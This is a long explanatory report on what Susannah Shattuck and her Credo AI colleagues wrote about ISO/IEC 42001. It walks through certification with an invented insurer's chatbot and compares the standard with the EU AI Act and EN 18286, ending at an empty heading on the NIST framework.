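# Susannah Shattuck on ISO/IEC 42001 and certifiable AI management systems

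## What has Susannah Shattuck said about ISO/IEC 42001?

ISO/IEC 42001, usually shortened to ISO 42001, is a voluntary international standard for how an organisation manages its artificial intelligence. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) published it on 18 December 2023.

ISO/IEC 42001 is a management-system standard. A management system is the set of policies, roles, processes and records that an organisation uses to set objectives and check that it meets them. An AI management system does this for the AI that the organisation develops, provides or uses. Companies already know this type of standard from ISO/IEC 27001, which covers information security management. Ehrik Aldana (2023), in *ISO/IEC 42001*, a post for the software company Credo AI, expected the new standard to play a similar role for AI. ISACA, a professional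 association for IT auditors, describes the structure as plan-do-check-act, in which the organisation plans its measures, carries them out, checks the results, corrects what went wrong and starts again.

ISO 42001 sets requirements for the organisation behind a product, whereas a product standard sets requirements for the product itself, such as how hot a heater's casing may become. The Responsible AI Institute uses this distinction to separate ISO 42001 from the standards that European bodies are writing for the EU AI Act. A company may hold an ISO 42001 certificate while one of its chatbots gives bad answers, because the auditor examined how the company manages its chatbots and did not grade the answers. Certification here means an independent body's written confirmation, after an audit, that the management system meets the standard. Accreditation is official recognition that the certification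 body is competent to do such audits.

ISO/IEC 42001 is often discussed alongside the EU AI Act and the NIST AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF). The EU AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is binding law that creates a common legal framework for AI across the European Union (Chaudhary, 2025, *How Can ISO/IEC 42001 & NIST AI RMF Help Comply*). The AI RMF is voluntary guidance that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology released in January 2023. Autio, Schwartz and colleagues later extended it to generative AI in *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework*.

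According to Credo AI's biography of Susannah Shattuck, her interest in AI governance dates from her time on the IBM Watson implementations team, where she saw how much can go wrong in developing a machine-learning system. She later built AI products at X (formerly Google X) and at Arthur, whose software monitors machine-learning models, then became Head of Product at Credo AI. The Org's *Susannah Shattuck*, a profile on a site of company organisation charts, adds that she worked on detecting algorithmic bias at IBM and lists her present job as Senior Product Manager, AI Data & Governance, at Google. The profile is undated, so the present job should be treated with some caution. FastCo Works, in *How a fully remote team uses AI to stay connected and creative* (2025), still introduced her as Credo AI's head of product on 15 January 2025, so any move came after that.

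Shattuck has published almost nothing about ISO 42001. Two co-authored posts from June 2024 mention it, and only the earlier one describes the standard, in half a sentence. She has written at length about AI governance in general, and that writing makes the half-sentence easier to understand.

### Her texts before the standard

In her slides for *Building "Responsible AI"*, a 2022 conference talk, Shattuck proposed checks at every stage of a project instead of a single ethics check. Teams first review the use case, which is one application of AI for one purpose in one setting. They then assess the data and the model, review risk and compliance, and continue audits for as long as the system runs. She told teams to ask who would be affected, what harm could follow, and which regulations or standards applied. She listed industry standards from NIST and the engineers' association IEEE as helpful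 tools, along with Credo AI's own product.

Shattuck (2022), in *What Is AI Governance and Why Should You Care?*, defined AI governance as the collection of policies and processes that brings people, tools and data together so that an organisation makes better decisions about how to build and use its AI. She compared it to a commercial flight, where pilots, mechanics and air traffic controllers each hold part of the information and need shared rules to decide whether the plane is ready to fly. She said the comparison is limited because engineers have decades of knowledge about aircraft, and an aircraft has one obvious goal, whereas AI is immature and people use it for many purposes. Governance therefore cannot be "one size fits all", she wrote, and its central challenge is balancing adaptability against standardisation. This is probably the most useful sentence she has published for anyone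 thinking about ISO 42001, and she published it in November 2022, 13 months before the standard came out.

The sequel to that essay, Credo AI's *Operationalizing Responsible AI*, is safer to credit to the company than to her. Credo AI conceded there that most use cases had no clear standards or benchmarks, using fairness as an example. A fair hiring tool might select men and women at similar rates, but a breast cancer detector that did so would be useless, because it needs to work equally well for each group. The company also mentioned that a legal team might need an audit report certified by an independent auditor, which is the closest the series comes to the idea of a certificate.

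In 2023 Shattuck shifted her public work to tools. In February she joined Elham Tabassi of NIST for a webinar on adopting the AI RMF, which Credo AI announced as *AI Risk Management 101* (2023). In May, in *Introducing GenAI Guardrails*, Shattuck (2023) divided a generative AI system into infrastructure, language model and application, and argued that each layer allows for its own controls, which are measures that reduce risk. For example, a filter on the application can stop a harmful answer before a user sees it, and a restriction in the infrastructure can keep prompts inside the company's firewall.

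The statement people most often associate with Shattuck is from Credo AI's July press release for a product called AI Registry: "The first step of governance is getting visibility into what needs to be governed." In *AI Registry*, Shattuck (2023) described a central database of every AI project in a company, with an owner for each and a person responsible for reporting how it turned out. The software suggests likely risks based on a description of where and how the company uses the system, and governance staff accept or adjust the suggestions. Executives can then sort projects by value and by risk. She also gave a business reason for the database, which is that risk teams often shut a project down after the company has already spent heavily on it.

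In the same post she wrote that the EU AI Act, the NIST framework "and ISO" all advise companies to begin with a registry. She did not name a particular ISO document, and ISO 42001 was still almost five months from publication, so she may not have been referring to that standard.

Gamboa, Fuelle and Shattuck (2023), in *Credo AI's Participation in IAPP Global AI Governance Conference*, came closer on 6 November, after a meeting of the privacy professionals' association IAPP. Their theme was the difference between privacy and AI governance. Privacy, they argued, calls for governance at the level of the organisation, while AI also needs requirements for each system, because the same model can be harmless in one place and dangerous in another. Their example is face recognition, which carries fairly low risk when it unlocks a phone and threatens civil liberties when police use it for surveillance.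 They then set out a path in five steps:

1. Build a comprehensive repository of AI use cases.
2. Monitor checks on models and data, through checklists.
3. Carry out technical and process evaluations across the whole life of the system.
4. Adapt to internal policies, regulation or industry standards.
5. Gain "certifiable recognition".

The last step looks like a forecast of ISO 42001, which was published six weeks later, but the three co-authors do not name the standard or explain who would certify what. The list appears under a heading about requirements for systems, so they may have meant a certificate for an individual AI system, whereas ISO 42001 certification covers an organisation's management system. The post shows that Shattuck put her name to certification as a goal, but little more than that.

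### What she wrote once the standard existed

Shattuck's direct remark on the standard appears in *Announcing the World's Largest GenAI Risk and Controls Library* (Shattuck and Stewart, 2024), dated 6 June 2024. It introduces a catalogue of nearly 700 AI risk scenarios with matching controls, including more than 400 new controls for generative AI based on a draft that NIST had released in April. Shattuck and Stewart explain that Credo AI's platform governs individual uses of AI as well as datasets and models, and that this fits emerging standards like ISO 42001, "which emphasizes both organization-level and use case-level governance". They use the remark to support a point about the product's design and do not discuss audits, certificates or any clause of the standard.

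The rest of the post is about how risk depends on context. The risks of an insurance company's chatbot vary with the policy, the claim and the customer, so even if a company can easily roll out one language model everywhere, it still has to understand each setting separately. Shattuck and Stewart then compare AI uses to freeway traffic, with low-risk uses as cars that should go at full speed and high-risk uses as trucks that need a weigh station.

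Eleven days later, Shattuck, Doria and Aldana (2024) mentioned ISO 42001 once in *What everyone is getting wrong about AI Governance*, alongside the EU AI Act, as a reason for companies to hurry. Many companies, they observe, ask whether they can adapt their existing privacy, security or model-risk procedures to cover AI, and the three answer with a flat no. Their best example is OpenAI's model GPT-4. One company might use it to search internal documents and another to help doctors reach a diagnosis, and these uses need very different safeguards even though the model is the same. A procedure that attaches its requirements to the model would miss this difference. They want a system of record covering use cases, models and datasets, in which the use case determines what the company requires of the models and datasets, "based on laws, regulations, and standards".

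Shattuck spoke on the same theme at a webinar on 27 June with Martin Stanley of the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, one of Autio's co-authors on the NIST generative AI document. Credo AI's *How NIST Pioneered GenAI Controls* (2024) promised to explain why companies should manage risk at the level of the use case. She was also a guest on The AI with Maribel Lopez, in the episode *Responsible Ai and Governance with Credo AI*, which Audible lists under 10 September 2024. According to the show notes, she said that eliminating every risk is neither possible nor practical, and that a good strategy includes allowing low-risk uses. The notes mention the EU AI Act but not ISO 42001.

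### What her colleagues wrote

People other than Shattuck wrote most of what Credo AI has published on the standard. Aldana wrote the December 2023 introduction and the product announcement of 16 April, *Credo AI Launches the Most Comprehensive Governance Solution* (2024). The announcement describes the standard's "emphasis on both organization-level and use case-level governance", a phrase Shattuck and Stewart repeated almost word for word seven weeks later. It reads like the company's settled line, so it is weak evidence of Shattuck's own reading of the standard. Aldana's announcement adds that a company needs evidence for each particular use, such as technical documentation, risk evaluations and impact assessments.

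Lucía Gamboa explained the standard to businesses in *What Are AI Standards?* (2024). *AI Standards Deep-Dive* (2024), which Gamboa, Fuelle and two co-authors wrote in collaboration with the Responsible AI Institute, is longer and compares the standard with the European approach. Stewart, writing without Shattuck in *Introducing Generative AI Vendor Registry* (2024), said that standards like ISO 42001 call specifically for governance fitted to context. Navrina Singh, Credo AI's founder and chief executive, used the strongest wording. In the company's June 2024 press release for the risk library, whose launch Shattuck and Stewart also announced, Singh said that ISO 42001 and the NIST draft "demand precise and individualized governance of AI systems".

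### The argument, reconstructed

Shattuck never set out a case for ISO 42001. The steps below are a reconstruction of one from her texts, with a note on how far she committed herself to each.

1. **The risk of an AI system depends on its context.** She states this repeatedly, with the insurance chatbot, the two uses of GPT-4 and the two uses of face recognition.
2. **Each use therefore needs its own assessment.** She states this too. It is already in the 2022 slides, and by June 2024 the use case sets the requirements for everything else.
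3. **Uses multiply, so a company needs an inventory, a way to sort uses by risk, and controls it can reuse.** All three parts are in her texts, though scattered: the inventory and the sorting in July 2023, the library of controls and the weigh station in June 2024.
4. **A standard gives this work a common form.** This is mostly inference. She wrote that requirements should draw on standards and that Credo AI's approach fits ISO 42001, and in 2022 she named standardisation as one half of the central challenge. She did not write that companies should adopt ISO 42001 in order to organise the work.
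5. **A certificate shows the work to outsiders.** This is inference as far as she is concerned. "Certifiable recognition" points in this direction without naming an audience. Aldana makes the claim outright when he writes that organisations will be able to certify and showcase that their AI deserves trust.

One weakness in this reconstruction is that if every use needs its own assessment, it is unclear how much a company can reuse. Shattuck's answer seems to be that the controls are standard and the context only determines which of them apply. The library works this way, with the software recommending controls for each use. This is reasonable as long as the company knows about the use and has described it correctly. But Credo AI's notice for the June webinar cites a Salesforce study in which more than half of employees were using generative AI tools that their employer had not approved, and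 a registry that relies on staff to enter their projects will miss many of those. Sorting uses by risk has a similar weakness, since someone has to assess each use at least roughly before letting it proceed.

### Credo AI's commercial interest

Credo AI earns money when companies accept this argument. Shattuck ran its product team, and her posts of May 2023, July 2023 and 6 June 2024 are all product announcements. The post of 17 June 2024 says that companies' existing procedures are inadequate and ends by recommending the Credo AI platform. The examples about context are convincing regardless of who gives them, but the advice against adapting existing procedures deserves more suspicion, because a seller of separate software would want customers to believe it.

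The company also has a commercial interest in the standard. In April 2024 Aldana announced an ISO/IEC 42001 "Policy Pack", a module that turns the standard into tasks, tracks compliance and produces reports for auditors. Shattuck's employer had been selling this product for less than two months when she made her remark about ISO 42001. In November 2024 Gamboa wrote in *Fast-track your ISO/IEC 42001 Compliance with Credo AI* (2024) that customers using the software would immediately meet 45% of the standard's requirements. Elsewhere in the post she called this a majority, but by Credo AI's own figure customers would still have more than half of the requirements left to meet.

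## What must a company do to be certified?

To be certified under ISO 42001, a company must meet the requirements in clauses 4 to 10 of the standard, decide which of 38 listed controls it needs, and have an outside auditor check the result. Clauses 1 to 3 contain only the scope, references and definitions. The official text is ISO/IEC's *Information technology* (2023), and the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Information Technology — Artificial Intelligence — Management System* (2024) reproduces it unchanged. The European standards body CEN approved the text without modification in March 2026, so the 2023 clauses are still current.

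Suppose an insurer has 40 AI use cases, including a pricing model, a fraud detector and a chatbot that answers policyholders' questions. The chatbot example comes from Shattuck and Stewart's post, but the insurer and all the figures about it are invented.

### Context, scope and leadership (clauses 4 and 5)

The company must first consider what its AI systems are for, what role it plays for each, which laws apply, and what interested parties expect (clause 4). The Cloud Security Alliance's *What are the ISO 42001 requirements* gives customers, suppliers, employees and regulators as examples of such parties. The company must also decide whether climate change is relevant. It then sets the scope of its management system and writes it down (clause 4.3).

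Our insurer puts all 40 use cases in scope. It has two roles for the chatbot, as a customer of the firm that supplies the language model and as a provider to the policyholders who use the chatbot.

Clause 5 requires top management to adopt an AI policy, supply resources and give someone the authority to keep the system in line with the standard and report on how it performs. The policy must commit the company to meeting applicable requirements and continuing to improve. The insurer's policy also promises that a customer can always reach a person, and an auditor can later hold the insurer to that promise.

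Neither clauses 4 to 10 nor the list of controls asks for an inventory of AI systems by name, which is a little surprising given how much weight Shattuck put on a registry. In practice a company can hardly consider the purpose of each system without a list of them. The standard does have five controls on documenting the data, tools, computing and people behind a system, and NIST matched the inventory item in its own framework to those five when it compared the framework with the final draft of ISO 42001. The insurer's entry for the chatbot looks like this:

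| Field | Chatbot entry (invented) |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Answers questions about cover and claim status; does not decide claims |
| Owner | Head of customer service |
| Model | Language model from an outside supplier, with its version number |
| Data | Policy documents, claim records, customer's name and policy number |
| People affected | 300,000 policyholders; 20,000 conversations a month, half of them about cover |
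| Risk before controls | High |
| Next assessment | January, or earlier if the model changes |

### Risk and impact (clause 6)

Before assessing any risks, the company needs risk criteria, rules for telling acceptable risks from unacceptable ones (clause 6.1.1). The insurer rates likelihood and consequence from 1 to 5 and multiplies them. It accepts scores up to 8, requires extra controls for scores from 9 to 15, and blocks the launch of anything above 15 until the score falls.

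Clause 6.1.2 requires a risk assessment process that gives consistent, valid and comparable results when repeated. The company must assess the possible consequences for itself, individuals and societies, estimate their likelihood where it can, compare the results with its criteria and decide which risks to deal with first.

Clause 6.1.4 also requires an AI system impact assessment, a documented study of how the system could affect individuals, groups and society. The assessment must cover intended use and foreseeable misuse, and consider the technical and social setting and the jurisdiction. ISO/IEC has since published separate guidance, *Information technology — Artificial intelligence (AI) — AI system impact assessment* (2025), with headings for the people directly affected, benefits and harms, system failures, misuse, and measures in response.

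The two assessments overlap, but the chatbot example shows one reason a company needs both. Suppose the chatbot tells a customer that storm damage is not covered when it is. The customer may never file the claim, which would save the insurer money. A risk team that thinks mainly about the insurer might rate this error 4 for likelihood and 2 for consequence, and accept the resulting score of 8. The impact assessment starts with the customer, who may be elderly or may have just lost the use of their home, and rates the consequence 5. The insurer must consider that finding in its risk assessment, so the score rises to 20 and the chatbot cannot launch until the insurer addresses the risk.

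| Risk (invented scores) | Before controls | Controls | After controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot says damage is covered when it is not | 4 × 4 = 16 | Tests before release; answers only from current policy documents | 2 × 4 = 8 |
| Chatbot says damage is not covered when it is | 4 × 5 = 20 | The same, and a member of staff checks each refusal before the customer sees it | 1 × 5 = 5 |
| Chatbot reveals another customer's claim | 2 × 5 = 10 | Access only to the logged-in customer's records | 1 × 5 = 5 |

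A customer could foreseeably misuse the chatbot by treating its answer as a binding decision, so the insurer also adds a notice on the screen.

### Annex A and the statement of applicability

Annex A of the standard lists 38 controls in nine groups. Most are a sentence long, and Annex B gives longer guidance on each.

| Group | Controls | What the insurer does for the chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| A.2 Policies | 3 | Applies the promise that customers can reach a person |
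| A.3 Internal organisation | 2 | Names an owner; gives staff a way to report concerns |
| A.4 Resources | 5 | Keeps the inventory entry up to date |
| A.5 Impact assessment | 4 | Assesses effects on policyholders and files the result |
| A.6 AI system life cycle | 9 | Tests, monitors and logs the chatbot |
| A.7 Data | 5 | Checks that policy documents are current |
| A.8 Information for interested parties | 4 | Tells customers they are using AI; takes reports of harm |
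| A.9 Use of AI systems | 3 | Sets rules for when staff take over |
| A.10 Third parties and customers | 3 | Divides duties with the model's supplier |

The life-cycle group is the largest and covers the most subjects. The AI Verify Foundation's *Crosswalk* (2024), which compares the standard with a testing framework from Singapore, matches this group to checks on explainability, security, robustness, fairness and human oversight, among others.

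A company does not have to use all 38 controls in Annex A. Under clause 6.1.3, it first determines which controls it needs to address its risks, then compares them with Annex A to check that it has not missed any, and adds its own where Annex A is not enough. Its statement of applicability must list the necessary controls and justify which controls it included and left out. Good reasons for leaving out a control include that it is not needed to address the assessed risks and that no outside requirement calls for it. A company can leave out a control entirely or only for particular AI systems. It does not have to justify departing from the guidance in Annex B.

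For example, the insurer keeps control A.7.6, on data preparation, for the pricing model it trains itself. It leaves the control out for the chatbot because the supplier trained the language model. An auditor might well object, since the insurer cuts its policy documents into short passages and labels them by product so that the chatbot can search them, which looks a lot like data preparation. The insurer would then need a better reason or would have to adopt the control. The insurer also adds its own control, an output filter that stops the chatbot from promising that a claim will succeed.

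This freedom applies only to controls. If the insurer left out all four controls on impact assessment, clause 6.1.4 would still require it to have an impact assessment process. The designated managers must also approve the treatment plan and accept any remaining risk.

### Running the system (clauses 6.2 to 10)

Clause 6.2 requires the company to set AI objectives, measurable "if practicable", and to give each one a responsible person and a deadline. The insurer's objective for the chatbot is that no more than 2% of answers about cover are wrong. Clause 7 deals with resources, competence, awareness, communication and documents. The 25 employees who take over conversations from the chatbot need training, and the insurer keeps records of it.

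Under clause 8, the company must carry out its plans. The insurer tests the chatbot on 500 questions and gets 30 wrong answers, or 6%. After it restricts the chatbot to current policy documents, the number falls to 7, or 1.4%, and the head of customer service signs the release. The company must repeat its risk and impact assessments at planned intervals and when something significant changes, and keep the results.

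Clause 9 requires the company to monitor performance, carry out internal audits with objective and impartial auditors, and put the results before top management for review. Clause 10 applies when the company finds a nonconformity, which is a failure to meet a requirement. The company must correct the problem, deal with the consequences, look for the cause, see whether the same thing could happen elsewhere, and later check that the remedy worked.

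By the time an outside auditor arrives, the chatbot's file should contain at least:

- the inventory entry and both assessments, with dates;
- the relevant part of the statement of applicability and the managers' acceptance of the remaining risk;
- test results and the release decision;
- event logs, monthly error figures and customer complaints;
- training records and the supplier's documentation;
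- internal audit findings and the corrections that followed.

### The audit

ISO writes standards but leaves certification to independent bodies. These bodies follow ISO/IEC 17021-1, a general standard that splits the first audit into two stages. Some also sell a preliminary audit. NSF's *ISO/IEC 42001 Artificial Intelligence Management System* recommends an optional baseline audit before the certification audit to find gaps early.

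Stage 1 is mostly a document review, and its main purpose is to decide whether the company is ready for stage 2. The auditor reads the scope, policy, risk method and statement of applicability, and checks that the company has planned its internal audits and management reviews and is carrying them out. An insurer with a good policy but no internal audit would probably have to delay stage 2.

In stage 2 the auditor looks at practice, through interviews, records and observation. There isn't time to examine all 40 use cases in full, so the auditor samples perhaps eight, including the chatbot and the pricing model. For the chatbot, the auditor might pick 20 conversations from one month's logs to see whether staff checked the refusals. The auditor might also follow two complaints through to the end, compare the dates of the test report and the release, and ask three employees what they do when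 a customer asks for a person.

Sampling can miss problems. If four of the 40 use cases had no proper risk assessment, a random sample of eight would miss all four about 39% of the time. Auditors can do better than chance by choosing the riskier systems, but they rely on the company's own list to identify them, so they are unlikely to find a use case that is missing from the list.

In this example the auditor notices that the supplier replaced the language model in March and that the insurer did not repeat its risk assessment. Clause 8.2 requires a new assessment after a significant change, so this is a nonconformity. Under ISO/IEC 17021-1, a nonconformity is major if it affects the management system's ability to achieve its intended results, and minor otherwise. A single missed assessment is probably minor. The same gap in five of the eight sampled systems would suggest that the process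 does not work, and an auditor could treat that as major. Before granting the certificate, the certification body must accept the company's plan for correcting a minor nonconformity or verify that a major one has been corrected. If it cannot verify the correction of a major nonconformity within six months of stage 2, it must repeat that stage.

The insurer traces the problem to its contract, which did not require the supplier to announce new versions. Five other use cases depend on the same supplier, so the insurer reassesses all six and changes the contract. Someone at the certification body who was not on the audit team then decides whether to certify.

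The certificate lasts three years. The auditor returns at least once each calendar year for a surveillance audit. This audit is shorter than the first and focuses on internal audits, management reviews, complaints, changes and earlier nonconformities. The company needs a full recertification audit in the third year, before the certificate expires.

### Who checks the certification bodies

A certification body can operate without accreditation, so a certificate alone does not prove that the auditor was competent. Accreditation bodies such as UKAS in Britain and COFRAC in France assess certification bodies for particular standards. The insurer should therefore ask whether its auditor is accredited for ISO 42001, since accreditation for information security would not be enough.

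Companies have been able to seek certification since December 2023, but there was no finished international standard specifically for auditors of AI management systems until ISO/IEC 42006 came out in July 2025. It adds requirements to ISO/IEC 17021-1 so that certification bodies have the competence and rigour to assess organisations that develop, deploy or offer AI (ISO/IEC, 2025). BSI's *BS ISO/IEC 42006:2025* (2025) explains that specific competence criteria are needed because the certification market is new. *New international standard sets rules for auditing AI management systems* (2025), from the Estonian standards body EVS, lists ethics, data quality, risk and transparency as areas where AI is unusually difficult to audit. An experienced security auditor might examine the chatbot's access rights well and still not notice that the 500 test questions were too easy.

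ISO/IEC notes that accreditation bodies can use ISO/IEC 42006 as the criteria for their own assessments. Certificates issued before its publication still have some value, but it makes sense to ask what AI expertise the audit team had.

### What the company decides for itself

The insurer put all 40 use cases in scope, but it could have limited the scope to the seven run by customer service and left out the pricing model. It would still have had to justify that scope against the issues and expectations it identified under clause 4. It could then have truthfully advertised an ISO 42001 certificate, and a customer who did not read the scope would probably have assumed that it covered pricing too. Anyone who relies on a certificate should read the scope first and then ask for the statement of applicability.

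The company also writes its own risk criteria. These have to fit its AI policy and the law, and an auditor can object if the insurer applies them inconsistently. But the standard does not require the insurer's scale or the line it draws between 8 and 9.

The standard also sets no performance threshold for any model. Annex B leaves acceptable error rates to the organisation. In its example, a company chooses the F1 score, a measure that combines false alarms and missed cases, and sets the value its system should reach. If the insurer's model gives one answer in each of 10,000 conversations about cover a month, the 2% limit allows 200 wrong answers. A competitor could choose 5%, allow 500, and hold the same certificate. Even when a system misses the company's own target, the guidance is to reconsider or manage the deficiencies, which might mean withdrawing the system or narrowing its use.

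The standard leaves the limits to the company because no single error rate would suit a chatbot, a fraud detector and a cancer test, and a standard for organisations of every kind could hardly list a rate for each use. A certificate is therefore evidence that the insurer sets limits, measures against them and reacts when it exceeds them. It isn't evidence that the limits are strict enough, so a buyer has to ask about that.

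### Is Shattuck's description accurate?

Shattuck and Stewart wrote that the standard emphasises governance at both the organisation and use-case levels. They are clearly right about the organisation, which is responsible for scope, leadership, competence, internal audit, management review and correction.

The text also supports the second half. According to the introduction, companies can apply the requirements so that each use case gets an appropriate level of control. Clause 6.1.1 ties risks to an AI system's application context and intended use, and clauses 6.1.4 and 8.4 require impact assessments that account for where the company deploys it. Control A.9.4 requires the company to use a system as intended.

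However, clauses 4 to 10 refer to AI systems and their intended uses, never to "use cases". A company that runs one language model in ten departments therefore has to decide whether it has one system or ten. A note to clause 6.1.1 allows companies to work with "groupings of AI systems", so the insurer could reasonably assess several similar document-search tools together. Unlike Credo AI, Danish Standards, the national standards body, describes the standard as a way to manage AI risks across an organisation rather than the details of specific applications.

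Shattuck's statement is accurate if "both" does not mean "equally". Most of the mandatory clauses concern the organisation, and the company has some freedom in how finely it divides its uses of AI. Singh's stronger claim that the standard demands "individualized" governance is an overstatement, because a company can group its systems and still conform.

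## Does certification satisfy the EU AI Act or the NIST framework?

An ISO 42001 certificate does not satisfy the EU AI Act. A certified company must still show that each of its high-risk AI systems complies with the Act, and the certificate creates no legal presumption of compliance. The NIST framework is voluntary and has no pass mark, so there is nothing for a certificate to satisfy.

The Act requires little of most AI systems. Its heaviest duties fall on providers of high-risk systems. A provider is, roughly, an organisation that develops a system, or has it developed, and then sells it or puts it to use under its own name. A system can be high-risk because it is used in a product that EU safety law already regulates, such as a medical device (Annex I), or because it is used for one of the sensitive purposes listed in Annex III, which include hiring, law enforcement, and pricing for life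 and health insurance.

Our invented insurer's chatbot and fraud detector are not on that list. The chatbot must tell customers that they are talking to a machine, but the duties below do not apply to it. If the insurer also sells health cover and its pricing model sets the premiums, that model is high-risk, and the insurer is its provider because it trained the model.

### Articles 9 and 17

Article 9 requires a risk management system for every high-risk AI system, from development until the provider retires it. The provider identifies known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. In the pricing model, postcodes might stand in for ethnic origin, so that some customers pay more for a reason the law forbids. The provider estimates the risks for the intended use and for foreseeable misuse, adds any risks it finds after release, and reduces them until the remaining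 risk is acceptable. It must also test the system before release, against metrics and thresholds set beforehand.

Most of this will look familiar to a company that has been through an ISO 42001 audit. Article 17 will look even more familiar because it requires a quality management system with written policies, procedures and instructions on 13 subjects, including design control, testing, data management, record-keeping and staff responsibilities. The requirements with only a loose counterpart in ISO 42001 are mostly the strategy for complying with the Act, the procedure for reporting serious incidents to the authorities, and the process for communicating with them.

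Insurers get a partial exception to Article 17. A financial institution that already follows EU rules on internal governance can rely on those rules for most of the article, but not for risk management, monitoring after release or incident reporting. A software firm that sold the same pricing model to insurers would have to meet the whole article.

For a health-insurance pricing model, the voluntary certificate involves more outside checking than the Act requires, since under the Act the provider assesses its own conformity. Among the uses listed in Annex III, only biometric systems, such as remote face recognition, can currently require assessment by an outside body.

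### How a standard gets legal force

EU product laws usually state broad requirements and leave the technical detail to standards. The Commission dates this approach to 1985 in an account in the European Ombudsman's files. Article 40 of the AI Act applies it to AI. The Commission asks the European standards bodies for a standard, their committees write it, and the Commission reviews it against the law. If the standard passes, the Commission publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal.

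That reference creates the presumption of conformity. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ* on AI standards, the presumption shifts the burden of proof, so a public authority that doubts a system has to show that it breaks the law. Under Article 40, as reproduced in ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 40 AI Act Harmonised standards and standardisation deliverables*, conformity is presumed only "to the extent that those standards cover those requirements". A provider can also prove compliance without the standard, but this takes more effort.

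ISO 42001 is not a harmonised standard under the Act. CEN approved it as a European standard in March 2026, but a European standard creates no presumption of conformity unless its reference is published in the Official Journal, and ISO 42001's has not been. The European Commission names ISO 42001 as its example of an international standard that does not fit the Act. It says the standard helps a company set up an AI management system, but that its goals and definitions do not match the quality management system the Act requires. The Commission therefore asked for a new standard.

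### From prEN 18286 to EN 18286

The new standard, EN 18286, is the first harmonised standard for the AI Act. The joint AI committee of the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC released the draft, CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18286* (2025), for comment in October 2025. The formal vote closed on 11 June 2026, according to iTeh Standards' catalogue entry, *EN 18286* (2026), and CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced publication on 30 July. The Commission published the standard's reference in the Official Journal on 14 October through Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274, according to the policy tracker Digital Policy Alert.

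Article 40(1) grants the presumption of conformity for the requirements in Section 2 of the Act's chapter on high-risk systems. Article 9 is in that section, but Article 17, on quality management, is in Section 3. The European Commission's revised request to the standards bodies also describes the presumption as covering Articles 9 to 15. Yet when the draft standard came out, Adam Leon Smith wrote in *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence* that its purpose was to give a presumption of conformity with Article 17. CEN-CENELEC promotes the finished standard as a clearer route to showing conformity with that article.

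Lawmakers seem to share this reading. When they amended Article 40(2) in July 2026, they referred to a presumption covering both sections, but they did not change the narrower wording of Article 40(1), which a lawyer could use to challenge this reading. The practical risk to providers is probably small, since an authority would find it awkward to fault them for following the standard that the Commission requested, reviewed and cited for this purpose.

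EN 18286 also covers only part of what a provider needs. The Commission requested standards in ten areas, including data quality, human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity. An insurer that fully followed EN 18286 would still have to show that its pricing model was accurate enough.

### How the two standards differ

ISO 42001 and the Act define risk differently. ISO 42001 defines it as the "effect of uncertainty", which can mean an effect on the company's own objectives, good or bad. The Act defines it as the probability of harm combined with its severity, and Article 9 is about harm to people's health, safety and fundamental rights. The October 2025 draft of EN 18286 has a separate set of definitions for terms relating to the Act. The difference is easy to exaggerate, because ISO 42001 also requires a company to assess the consequences for individuals and society. But it doesn't specify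 how much weight those consequences should get against the company's other aims. The Act does not allow a company to accept an unlawful risk to a customer in order to avoid losing revenue.

ISO 42001 and EN 18286 both set requirements for an organisation, although the usual summary is that ISO 42001 covers organisations and the European standards cover products. They differ in what the organisation has to achieve. Smith explains that "quality" in the draft of EN 18286 means compliance, and a provider has to comply separately for each AI system. The Joint Research Centre, the Commission's research service, wrote in 2024 that the presumption of conformity would apply to AI systems developed in accordance with the standards. An ISO 42001 certificate belongs to the company and can cover 40 use cases at once.

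The two standards also have different users. ISO 42001 is open to any organisation that develops, provides or uses AI, whereas EN 18286 is mainly for those that put high-risk systems on the market or into service. A hospital that only uses a diagnostic tool could get an ISO 42001 certificate but would have little reason to adopt EN 18286.

Under ISO 42001, the company sets its own acceptable level of risk, and an auditor mostly checks that it applies its own criteria consistently. The EU AI Act gives no number either. Article 9 requires the remaining risk to be "judged to be acceptable" but doesn't specify who judges it, so in practice the provider makes the first judgment. But a market surveillance authority can disagree and order the provider to correct the system or withdraw it. An ISO 42001 auditor has no power to take a product off the market, and a company that loses its certificate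 can keep selling.

Harmonised standards affect what counts as compliance, since an authority will usually start from them, and unelected committees write them. On 27 November 2026 the EU's ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission to make the development of EU AI standards more transparent (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

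### The new deadlines

The duties on high-risk systems were due to start on 2 August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them less than a month before that date. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III, such as our pricing model, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in the regulated products of Annex I. The regulation cites the late arrival of standards and the slow appointment of national authorities among its reasons.

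Besides the postponement, all small and medium-sized enterprises can now use a simplified form of the quality management system, an option the Act originally reserved for the very smallest firms. The Commission must also publish guidelines by 1 August 2027 on how companies can fit the Act's risk and quality management requirements into systems they already run under product law.

The rule on older systems may matter most to a company deciding whether to seek certification. If the insurer starts using its pricing model before 2 December 2027, the high-risk duties apply only if it later makes significant changes to the model's design. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless, but a private insurer has no such deadline, so an unchanged model could stay outside Articles 9 and 17 for years. An ISO 42001 audit might then be the only outside check on how the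 company manages the model, which is a better argument for the certificate than any claim that it prepares a company for the Act.

### Credo AI's predictions

In December 2023 Aldana expected companies to use ISO 42001 to certify that their AI systems met safety and ethical norms. He was wrong about the certificate, which covers the management system, not the AI systems inside it. His comparison with ISO/IEC 27001 has held up better, since that certificate also covers a management system, in this case for security, and does not guarantee that any one server is safe.

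Credo AI itself corrected this account in a longer comparison that Gamboa, Fuelle and two co-authors published in 2024. The comparison separates standards for organisations from standards for products and puts ISO 42001 in the first group. This is much closer to the Commission's position, although EN 18286 has since made that distinction a little less clear. The company deserves some credit, because it was selling ISO 42001 compliance software at the time and the vaguer claim would have been easier to market.

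Shattuck made neither statement, and she never wrote that ISO 42001 certification would satisfy the Act. The closest she came was in June 2024, when she named the standard and the Act together as reasons for companies to hurry, but that does not imply that meeting one would satisfy the other.

### The NIST framework

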